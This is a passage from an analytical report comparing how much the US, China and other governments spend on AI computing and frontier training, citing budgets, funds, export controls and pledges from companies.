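Diffusion matters again once a government has the more capable system, because its armed forces must then adopt it. Hegseth's memorandum is good evidence that this is difficult. The Department of War lists obstacles in data sharing, security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring, and has a board that meets monthly to remove them. If a force needs an order to adopt commercial models within 30 days, slow adoption might well waste much of a six-month lead. Cyber operations are the main exception, since a small team can use a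 new model without new factories or a reorganised army.

If the reply is right, it strengthens the case for public money, but mainly for research computing. The lead would come from running large numbers of automated researchers and their experiments, which count as part of a developer's yearly computing spending. A single enormous training run might contribute to the lead, but it would compete with those experiments for chips.

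The US government has not taken either side. In its August 2026 strategy, the White House says that approaching or achieving AGI "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats", but lists it among technologies whose timing and security implications remain uncertain. It wants the United States to lead in these technologies so that a breakthrough elsewhere does not surprise the country. That aim requires staying at the frontier, but not necessarily advancing it faster than companies would. The White House also tells federal agencies to complement rather than compete with private research spending, and to bear more of the cost where security needs are critical and companies have little incentive to invest. Under that rule, paying for frontier training would make sense only if private funding fell short of what the government thought national security required.

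## What has the United States done to stay ahead, and how much of it is public money?

The US government has done a lot to keep American AI companies ahead of China's, but most of it takes little public money. Federal spending that outsiders can trace to AI computing came to less than $2 billion in fiscal 2026. The Trump administration asked for about $50 billion for fiscal 2027, nearly all of it for the Pentagon, but Congress has not agreed to the request.

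Announcements of federal money often mix sums at different stages of the budget process. The president requests an amount for each fiscal year, which starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year. Congress then decides how much to appropriate, which means passing a law that lets an agency spend money for a stated purpose. The agency commits the money through grants and contracts, and the Treasury pays it out later, sometimes over several years. Most of these sums pay for machines, buildings and research across the government, so they are better compared with a country's yearly spending on AI infrastructure than with the cost of one training run.

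### The Genesis Mission

The best-known federal programme is the Genesis Mission for AI in science, which began in November 2025. The Department of Energy is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-driven experiments, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In the order launching the mission, Trump called the race for AI dominance "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the order set no budget, as Scientific American noted.

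In March 2026, the Department of Energy offered $293 million for teams to apply AI to more than 20 scientific and technical problems (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). The awards are small by the standards of AI companies. First-phase projects receive $500,000 to $750,000, and second-phase projects receive $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Liu's *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (2026). The department chose 278 projects in July. In October it added 12 second-phase projects worth $159 million, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

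Some reports make the programme look much bigger. Skinner (2026) wrote that the 278 awards would share up to $5 billion. That can't be right, because the largest possible award for every project would total only $4.2 billion, and the department had offered only $293 million. The department gave no dollar total for the awards, as the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* pointed out. The $5 billion almost certainly comes from a different announcement at the same summit, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That total covers contributions from more than 15 agencies, including datasets and the use of research facilities as well as grants. The White House did not break it down by agency or year.

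Skinner also lists what individual agencies announced that day, which accounts for part of the total:

- The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. One of its projects, a computing system for biological defence, would grow from $30 million to $150 million.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, awarded $400 million over four years for 20 laboratories that scientists can program remotely. It also offered $183 million for data services and datasets.

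Together with the Energy Department's $293 million, these come to about $2.4 billion, less than half of what the White House announced. More than half of that $2.4 billion is Pentagon money for fiscal 2027, which Congress has not yet appropriated. Some of the remainder is probably health research, and some may be programmes that already existed.

GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* mentions a further $1 billion partnership between the Energy Department and Japan, announced in June. Japan's share does not count as US spending.

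Very little of this could enlarge a frontier training run. The biggest Genesis award would cover 2–3% of the cost of the largest run on public record, and it has to fund the team for three years. The mission's projects also need specialised models, which can be far smaller than those AI companies sell. For example, the White House wants government researchers to train models on hundreds of subtypes of childhood cancer and to search 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft.

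In its fiscal 2027 budget, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum in the Energy Department. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, reports that the money would support three AI supercomputers, called Lux, Equinox and Solstice, and some work on quantum computing. The department planned to take all of it from funds that Congress had already appropriated for hydrogen projects, so the request would add no new money.

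Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Senate's draft bill allows about $468 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices. House appropriators gave the new office no money but gave the department's existing Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the president wanted, as the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) shows, so they may have objected more to the reorganisation than to the spending. The department is running on fiscal 2026 funding levels until 11 December. Darío Gil, the Genesis Mission's director, told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding".

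### Companies' gifts to the government

Company pledges often appear next to the federal figures but are not public money. In October 2026 eleven companies promised the Genesis Mission a combined $2.4 billion. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the chip designer AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the pledges are credits and software tools, and that the White House did not explain how the companies valued them or when they would deliver them. If the companies used their normal prices, supplying the credits will cost them less than $2.4 billion.

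The Energy Department had already announced more than $800 million in partner commitments in July. FedScoop later reported that all industry commitments totaled $2.5 billion. That is well below the sum of the two announcements, so they probably overlap.

These pledges move computing from companies to public research, the opposite of a subsidy for training. They are also small for the companies. Anthropic will spread its $150 million over three years, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*. That is $50 million a year, or about 0.1% of its yearly computing bill of roughly $40 billion. Federal contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so government purchases don't pay for much of its training either.

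### The Pentagon's $46 billion request

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. Most of that was for drones and other unmanned vehicles, and very little was for large-scale computing.

The fiscal 2027 request includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, drawing on the Pentagon's budget documents in *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, divides this into $29.5 billion for supercomputers and AI chips, $12.3 billion for data centres, and $4.2 billion for related equipment. An American article, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026), also gives the $29.5 billion figure, citing a DefenseScoop report on the budget documents.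 The Pentagon calls the initiative "AI Arsenal" in those documents.

This would be capital spending, and large enough to matter even to the leading companies. At about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, based on Amazon's Indiana data centre, $46 billion would buy roughly 920,000 of them, or about 60% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Using them all together, the Pentagon could finish a training run more than five times the size of Grok 4's in 100 days.

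It has announced no such plan. Edwards quotes a Pentagon official who described the money as an investment in "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure", and Hegseth's January memorandum relies on commercial models. Most of the machines would probably run those models on secret data. While chips are scarce, an order this large could even leave private developers with fewer.

Congress also seems unlikely to provide the money soon. The administration put the $46 billion in a separate $350 billion defence package that it wants to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve certain budget measures by simple majority. MeriTalk reports that House appropriators called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary defence bill. MeriTalk's examples of what would move are missile defence,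 autonomous systems and munitions.

Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Hegseth had already promised to keep pushing for the $350 billion whatever the result, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Pass Energy And Water Bill With Less NNSA Funds*. But Republicans would need to pass the package before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was "out of time" for it, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

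The US government also reportedly plans to spend $9 billion on computing for the intelligence agencies. Congress funds those agencies largely in secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has appropriated the money or how many years the spending would cover.

### Earlier calls for much larger sums

Official advisers and senators have urged Congress to spend much more on AI. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defence, proposed doubling federal funding for non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. A bipartisan group of senators endorsed the $32 billion target in 2024.

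Fiscal 2026 ended without anything close to it. Congress gave the NSF $8.8 billion for research and education in every field of science after rejecting Trump's proposed 57% cut, FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported. For fiscal 2027 Trump again asked for a deep cut, to $4.0 billion. The NSF would lose $4.8 billion in a single year, almost as much as the whole Genesis commitment, parts of which run for several years.

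Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, told Liu that the Genesis grants were useful but could not replace the NSF, which had funded much of the early research behind today's AI. A cut to the NSF would reduce the number of new researchers, which matters more if Ding is right about diffusion. It would probably not affect the training budgets of OpenAI or Google in the next few years.

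The second call came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" with two main instruments. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give AI goods the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, so that suppliers had to fill those orders first. The commission did not say how much the programme should cost.

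Congress has neither created nor funded the AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project that the commission proposed. Its closest step was a provision in the defence policy act for fiscal 2026 that told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee can study the subject and recommend policies, but it has no money to build anything. A year after the commission's report, Trump used the same comparison for Genesis, a programme for scientists.

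One idea from that debate did become policy. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, suggested that faster permits for data centres could be part of a partnership between government and industry. The Trump administration has since made permits and land a central part of its AI policy.

### Measures that cost the Treasury little

The 2025 AI Action Plan contains more than 90 federal policy actions, but it can't appropriate money, so agencies have to carry it out with whatever Congress gives them. Much of the plan calls for removing obstacles. A House Republican Policy Committee memo on the Genesis order lists it alongside Trump's January 2025 order to revoke or revise several of Biden's AI rules. Deregulation costs the government almost nothing and may save companies some time and money, though they spend little on legal compliance compared with chips and power.

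Land could make more difference, since developers struggle to find large sites with enough electricity. At the end of November 2026 the Army invited companies to propose commercial projects at nine bases (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Army Opens Military Bases to Commercial AI Data Centers*). *AI Fortresses Rising Inside U.S. Bases*, an article on the partisan website Conservative Free Press, describes the terms of the Army's earlier projects. Companies finance, build and own the data centres under 50-year leases. They pay the Army in computing power instead of cash and sell the rest on the open market. The investment firm Carlyle plans to open a data centre on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas in 2027. CyrusOne, a data-centre company, is due to open one on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah in 2029. The Air Force is offering more than 3,000 acres at five bases.

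These leases involve public resources, even though they need no appropriation. The Army gives up rent it could have charged and receives computing power it would otherwise have had to buy. Neither appears in the budget as AI spending. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that some lawmakers want closer oversight and that the House's defence spending bill now requires scrutiny of proposed data centres on bases.

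A base lease and Trump's July 2025 order to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres can both make more computing available sooner. This helps a developer that has the money for training but can't find the capacity, though neither measure provides any of that money.

The United States has also used export controls to try to hold China back. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia responded by designing chips just below the limits, including the H800, and a year later the department tightened the rules to cover those chips. The Trump administration has since loosened export policy. In May 2025 it dropped a rule from Biden's last days in office that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more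 powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

The export controls hold China back, which lets the United States keep the same lead while spending less, but they don't add to any American training budget. The government spends little on them. In its summary of *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposes $414 million for the bureau that enforces export controls on every kind of technology, not just AI. Chip companies bear most of the cost through lost sales. The government's share of revenue from H200 sales to China gives it a reason to want more of those sales, which conflicts with the purpose of the controls.

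The government also helps companies sell AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote the export packages that the AI Action Plan proposes, and federal lenders can help finance them. The Senate committee's draft provides $590 million for the agency that promotes American exports, but that money covers goods of every kind. Foreign sales could increase training budgets by giving developers more revenue.

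"National champions" are firms that a government favours because it considers them important to the country. Giving AI companies this label costs nothing, and it would affect training budgets only if contracts or money came with it.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, is mainly a coordinating body. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its job is to keep America in the lead and to handle relations with companies, consumers and other groups. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Its report, due within 120 days, could recommend spending, but only Congress could appropriate the money.

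Trump created the force days after the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. They promised internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. The companies must pay for these themselves, so the accord will raise training costs only slightly, if at all.

### Federal money beside commercial capital spending

The table below adds up the federal money that could plausibly count as AI computing. It compares the fiscal 2026 total with the $800 billion that American companies are investing in AI infrastructure in 2026, and the fiscal 2027 total with the $1 trillion that Moody's expects in 2027.

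| Federal money | Stage | Amount | Share of companies' AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department scientific computing, 2026 | Appropriated | $1.1 billion | 0.1% |
| Energy Department's first Genesis call, 2026 | Offered as grants over several years | $0.3 billion | Under 0.1% |
| Pentagon's Genesis projects, 2026 | Pentagon expected to commit it | Over $0.2 billion | Under 0.1% |
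| **Total, 2026** | | **About $1.6 billion** | **0.2%** |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure, 2027 | Requested | $46 billion | 4.6% |
| Pentagon's Genesis projects, 2027 | Planned | Over $1.3 billion | 0.1% |
| Energy Department's AI and quantum office, 2027 | Requested; both chambers refused | $1.2 billion | 0.1% |
| Energy Department scientific computing, 2027 | Requested | $1.1 billion | 0.1% |
| **Total, 2027** | | **About $50 billion** | **5%** |

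The 2026 total is a rough estimate. It counts the Energy Department's scientific computing budget, which also pays for mathematics, networks and physics simulations and may already include some of the Genesis grants. It leaves out classified programmes and the cloud services that agencies buy for everyday work. Even if the true figure were five times as high, it would be only 1% of what companies invest.

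The $46 billion would raise federal spending on AI computing from almost nothing to about what one leading developer spends on computing in a year. Without it, the government would probably spend $2 billion to $4 billion on AI computing in fiscal 2027, depending on what Congress does with the Energy Department and the Pentagon's Genesis projects. Moody's expects companies to raise their yearly spending by about $200 billion over roughly the same period, an increase more than four times the size of the Pentagon's whole request.

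## How much do China and other governments spend on AI?

China's government probably spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, while publicly traceable US federal spending on AI computing was less than $2 billion in fiscal 2026. According to Fintech News Hong Kong, Bank of America forecast that AI capital spending in China would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) in 2025, with the government supplying up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion).

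Most of the Chinese government's AI money goes into chips, data centres and stakes in startups, so it counts towards the country's yearly capital spending on AI infrastructure and is a poor guide to the cost of a training run. Private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek train China's best models and, as far as outsiders can tell, pay for most of that training themselves.

### How state money reaches Chinese AI companies

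Chinese local governments used to rely heavily on cash subsidies and tax breaks. Their budgets tightened after about 2021, and the central government now prefers to steer money through funds and banks, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a paper for the research institute RAND (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026).

China invests public money in AI mainly through government guidance funds. A government provides the initial money and sets the priorities, then professional managers choose companies and bring in private investors. China had fewer than 100 of these funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024.

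Chinese government money often passes through several layers of funds. In 2025 the central government launched a 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) venture fund that invests in three regional funds, which in turn invest in smaller funds, usually run by private managers. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang describes how each layer adds its own conditions. On paper such funds can wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also let investors demand their money back, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a stock-market listing. These terms are poorly suited to funding a frontier training run, because a developer can charge a high price for the resulting model only briefly.

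The state has put more into chips. Its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the Ministry of Finance holds the largest stake in the newest round, alongside state banks and investment firms linked to local governments. In January 2025 the government set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for early-stage AI projects. Part of that money came from the Big Fund's third round, according to the South China Morning Post, so adding the two funds together counts some of it twice.

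Bank loans remain the main source of finance for Chinese companies, and the government tells state-owned banks which industries to favour. A loan costs the public something only if the bank charges less than the market rate or the borrower fails to repay. That makes the banks' contribution very hard to measure.

Local governments also lower the price of computing. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Many cities and provinces issue computing vouchers, which companies exchange for time in a data centre to train or run models. A typical voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, and Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered up to 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), according to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025).

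Vouchers are the only instrument here that can pay for training directly, but they are tiny. Zhejiang's maximum is less than 1% of the $141 million that MiniMax, a fairly small developer, spent on research computing in a year.

State-owned telecom companies, mainly China Mobile and China Telecom, build and run data centres that other companies can use. Government purchases also provide some revenue, but DiPippo and colleagues find that these, like subsidies and tax breaks, have levelled off or fallen since about 2022. Instead, officials increasingly tell companies what to buy, which moves the cost from the public budget to the companies. The state also owns 1–2% of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent through "golden shares", which give it powers such as board seats and vetoes but bring the companies almost no money.

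### Why the estimates disagree

Published figures for Chinese AI spending range from tens of billions of dollars to more than a trillion, largely because they measure different things.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Capital committed to guidance funds by the end of 2024, all industries | 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) |
| DiPippo and colleagues | Commitments to guidance funds by 2025, all industries | Over 13 trillion yuan, about half of it invested |
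| Bank of America | AI capital spending in 2025, state and private | 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) |
| Renmin University | AI investment in 2025 by large technology companies and three state telecoms | 490 billion yuan (about $69 billion) |
| Moody's | All capital spending by leading technology companies | $65 billion in 2025, $140 billion in 2026 |
| A stockbroking firm, in AASTOCKS | All capital spending by ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026 | $100 billion |
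| Draft government plan | State-led data centres over five years | About 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) |

The trillion-dollar figures are the most misleading because they cover every industry and add up pledges made over many years. Wang's total also includes vehicles for ordinary infrastructure. Without those, it drops to 6.4 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.4 trillion. The 13 trillion yuan total probably counts targets too. Many funds never raise what they announce. A study of 1,849 guidance funds, cited by DiPippo and colleagues, found that by 2021 only 26% had reached their target size and only about a third had made any investments.

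Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Wang. A quarter of 7.7 trillion yuan would be about $270 billion, but that would be spread over more than two decades, and Wang includes chipmakers and their suppliers among the recipients.

The yearly figures are closer together. Bank of America's forecast implies that the state supplied up to 57–67% of China's AI capital spending in 2025, leaving 200 billion to 300 billion yuan from private companies. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports that Renmin University researchers expected 490 billion yuan from companies alone. The state-owned telecoms may explain much of the difference, because forecasters can reasonably count them as either government or business.

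Private spending has since risen quickly. Moody's expects it to more than double in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. AASTOCKS reported a lower forecast from a stockbroking firm, but it covers only four companies. If the state still spends about 400 billion yuan a year and the companies spend the $140 billion that Moody's forecasts, the state's share has fallen to roughly 30%. This is a guess, since no forecaster in the table gives a state share for 2026, and not all the companies' capital spending is for AI.

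The draft plan in the last row would keep state spending at about that level. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that officials were drafting plans for a network of computing hubs, which state telecoms would mostly run. Long-term government bonds and state investment funds would supply most of the money, and bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. The plan averages $59 billion a year over five years, which is somewhat more than the Pentagon's one-time request to Congress for $46 billion and about 7% of what American companies are investing in 2026.

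When Avcioglu (2026) wrote *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, the government had not confirmed the plan. Officials were also considering adding the power grid, which would raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan ($738 billion). Most of that larger total would be for power infrastructure.

### What the five-year plan and "AI Plus" pay for

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 makes chips a top priority, calling for "extraordinary measures" on a short list of core technologies that includes integrated circuits. The government was also considering up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies for chip companies, according to a Bloomberg report that the German research institute MERICS cites.

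The plan's other computing goal is to make fuller use of the machines China already has. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that a national network is to send work to data centres with spare capacity, and that local officials face tighter limits on building new ones. After a building boom that began in 2023, many data centres stood idle or ran at 20–30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

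Pooling spare capacity helps with serving customers and running small experiments, but much less with a frontier training run. The chips in a large run constantly exchange results, so developers want them in one place or connected by very fast links. Many half-empty data centres in different provinces, with different chips, can't easily replace one big site.

The "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set adoption targets but have no budget of their own. Neither policy specifies an amount for frontier training.

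Some analysts think this understates the state's interest in frontier AI. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that Chinese leaders treat adoption and frontier research as two halves of one policy and see AGI as a capability the country must own. Johnson cites state-built computing centres, research programmes and competitions, which are good evidence that officials want frontier models. But a computing centre supports frontier training only if a developer can use most of it for months, and research grants and competitions normally pay for much smaller projects.

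Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that the Chinese state and its banks should pay for more computing centres, even if they waste some of the money. The argument is that investors capture too little of AI's value to fund enough of it on their own. In the United States an overexcited stock market happens to make up the shortfall, but China has no such market.

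### What Chinese developers earn and spend

China's six leading AI companies together have about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The two American companies' annualized revenue was $105 billion in August, so if that ratio applies, the six Chinese companies bring in around $10 billion a year. One reason for their lower revenue is that most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models for free.

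Alibaba publishes separate results for the unit that contains its model laboratory and its Qwen apps. In the third quarter of 2026, the unit had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan (about $0.7 billion) and an operating loss of 10.5 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). The loss includes the cost of serving users, so it doesn't measure training costs.

The big technology companies cover such losses from their other businesses, but that is getting harder. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% from a year earlier to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the quarter, and the company spent 34.5 billion yuan more than it took in, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), more than in all of 2025, and had negative free cash flow of 69 billion yuan, according to City News Service's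 *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*.

Alibaba could still raise about $10 billion by selling new shares in August. Smaller developers have fewer options. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) have fallen to roughly a tenth of their peak. Chan told a US House committee in April that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, lack both chips and capital.

State money can help AI developers without funding training runs directly. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* suggests that state investors can take on slow projects such as data centres, power lines and chip factories while company profits are under pressure. A developer that rents cheap capacity in a state-built data centre has more money left for research. This indirect support is probably the largest public contribution to Chinese model training, though no budget records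 it as spending on training.

### How export controls limit what the money buys

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips that they weren't allowed to import. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimated in October that China could use 4.6 million H100-equivalents of computing from all sources, including smuggling. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027. The Russian technology site ServerNews reported both figures. Rented foreign capacity supplied about 1 million in 2026 and would supply 2.8 million by the end of 2027. American-designed chips would make up about 65% of the 2027 total.

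A US rule issued on 16 November closes much of the rental market to Chinese companies. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 35% utilisation, 750 H100s could do about 2e24 FLOP in 100 days, around 0.5% of the computing used to train Grok 4.

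The Commerce Department will judge licence applications case by case, so some large rentals may continue. If they all ended, the institute's forecast for 2027 would fall from 8.8 million H100-equivalents to 6 million. China would still have more computing power than it has today, but its biggest developers would lose the machines they have used for their best models.

China can't easily make up the shortfall with imports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the Commerce Department's agreement in January to consider some sales of advanced chips to China case by case. But Nvidia said in November that it was "no longer shipping" chips such as the H200, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

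For now, Chinese factories cannot match Nvidia's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips that Nvidia ships worldwide. The main bottleneck is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, which the Big Fund's billions could eventually ease.

The effects on training have already begun. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule would probably delay the company's next models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Zhipu has also postponed releases. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and its overall investment. So export controls can reduce how much Chinese companies spend, as well as what each yuan buys. More public money would not help Alibaba much if it is cutting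 back because it can't get chips.

China trails the United States by much less in model performance than in computing. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as the best American ones did six and a half months earlier. The institute attributes part of the narrow gap in performance to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If American developers get better at preventing distillation, China will need more computing to stay as close.

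### What other governments spend

Most other governments' AI programmes are much smaller than China's, and most of the money in the largest announcements is private. The table shows the amounts that governments or companies first announced.

| Programme | Year | Amount | Public share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Stargate | 2025 | $500 billion over four years | **Mostly private**; no federal money | Data centres for OpenAI |
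| France: investment pledges | 2025 | €109 billion (about $113 billion) | **Mostly private**, much of it foreign | Data centres |
| European Union: AI gigafactories | 2025 | €20 billion (about $21 billion) | A minority | Four or five large sites for training models |
| United Kingdom: AI action plan | 2025 | £2 billion ($2.7 billion) to 2030 | All | Public supercomputers and other AI programmes |
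| Saudi Arabia: Humain | 2025 | No single total | State-owned company | Data centres, models and applications |
| Japan: chips and AI | 2024 | Over ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) to 2030 | All, including loans and guarantees | Mainly chip manufacturing |
| South Korea: AI budget | 2026 | ₩10.1 trillion (about $7 billion) proposed for one year | All | Adoption, computing and Korean models |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | 2024 | ₹103 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years | All | Computing, models and education |
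| Singapore: AI strategy | 2024 | S$1 billion (about $0.7 billion) over five years | All | Computing, talent and industry |

The founding investors in Stargate are OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, 2026). MGX is an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, so Stargate includes some state money, but it comes from the United Arab Emirates. Writers often mistake Stargate for a US government programme because Trump announced it at the White House. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, wrongly names the US government as a partner and calls the venture the most ambitious sovereign investment in computing to date.

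The French total has a similar make-up. President Macron announced it at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The largest pledge was €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield promised another €20 billion. France contributes land, quick permits and nuclear power, much as the US Army contributes land on its bases, and little of this would appear as AI spending in its budget.

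The EU's gigafactories are the most clearly connected to frontier training, because the European Commission wants them for building very large models. Each site is planned to have about 100,000 advanced chips. If these were only as fast as H100s, a site could do about 3e26 FLOP in 100 days, or 60% of the compute used to train Grok 4. But the Commission expects companies to pay for most of each site and share the machines with universities and start-ups, so no single developer could count on having a whole site to itself for months.

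Japan's programme is large mainly because it includes chip factories, especially those of the state-backed manufacturer Rapidus. South Korea's $7 billion is for a single year, so it is more substantial than it seems next to other countries' multiyear totals. India's mission averages about $250 million a year, about half the cost of a training run like Grok 4's, and it also has to pay for education and support for start-ups. Singapore has set aside S$500 million for high-performance computing, according to *Hungary and AI* (2025).

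### Has any government paid for a frontier training run?

As far as outsiders can tell, no government has yet paid for the whole training run of a frontier model, though secret programmes may exist. State investors own shares in several Chinese developers, and the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded in a joint report that state policy and capital support the worldwide spread of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. But developers can spend money from state funds on salaries, data or customers as well as training.

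Gulf states have also bought shares in American developers. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, about six times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4. That money bought a stake in the whole company rather than paying for a particular model.

The clearest case of a state paying directly for a large training run is Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023. At the time, it was one of the best models anyone could download, though weaker than GPT-4. The institute used about 7 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s to train it, which would cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour.

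Japan plans to spend far more. In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported that the government would provide about ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) over five years to a new company, backed by SoftBank and others, to develop a Japanese general-purpose model. This appears to be the largest sum any government has publicly earmarked for developing such a model. It averages $1.3 billion a year, about 3% of Anthropic's yearly spending on computing, and would have to cover experiments as well as final training runs.

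## How much have states spent on past national projects, and how did forecasters use those figures?

There is no known state-funded frontier training run, so forecasters estimate how much a government might pay from past national projects. Most start with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. People often misquote their costs, and some well-known forecasts of AI spending rely on the misquoted figures. Each project's cost also includes a whole national effort, with factories, salaries and testing, so it is more comparable to a country's yearly capital spending on AI infrastructure than to the cost of one training run.

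### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The standard comparison is Deborah Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The table gives Stine's figures and adds two calculated rows, one for the Manhattan Project's peak yearly cost in dollars and one for what the same shares would come to in today's economy of about $33 trillion.

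| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1942–46 | Fiscal 1960–73 |
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Peak yearly cost at the time | About $0.9 billion | $3.0 billion |
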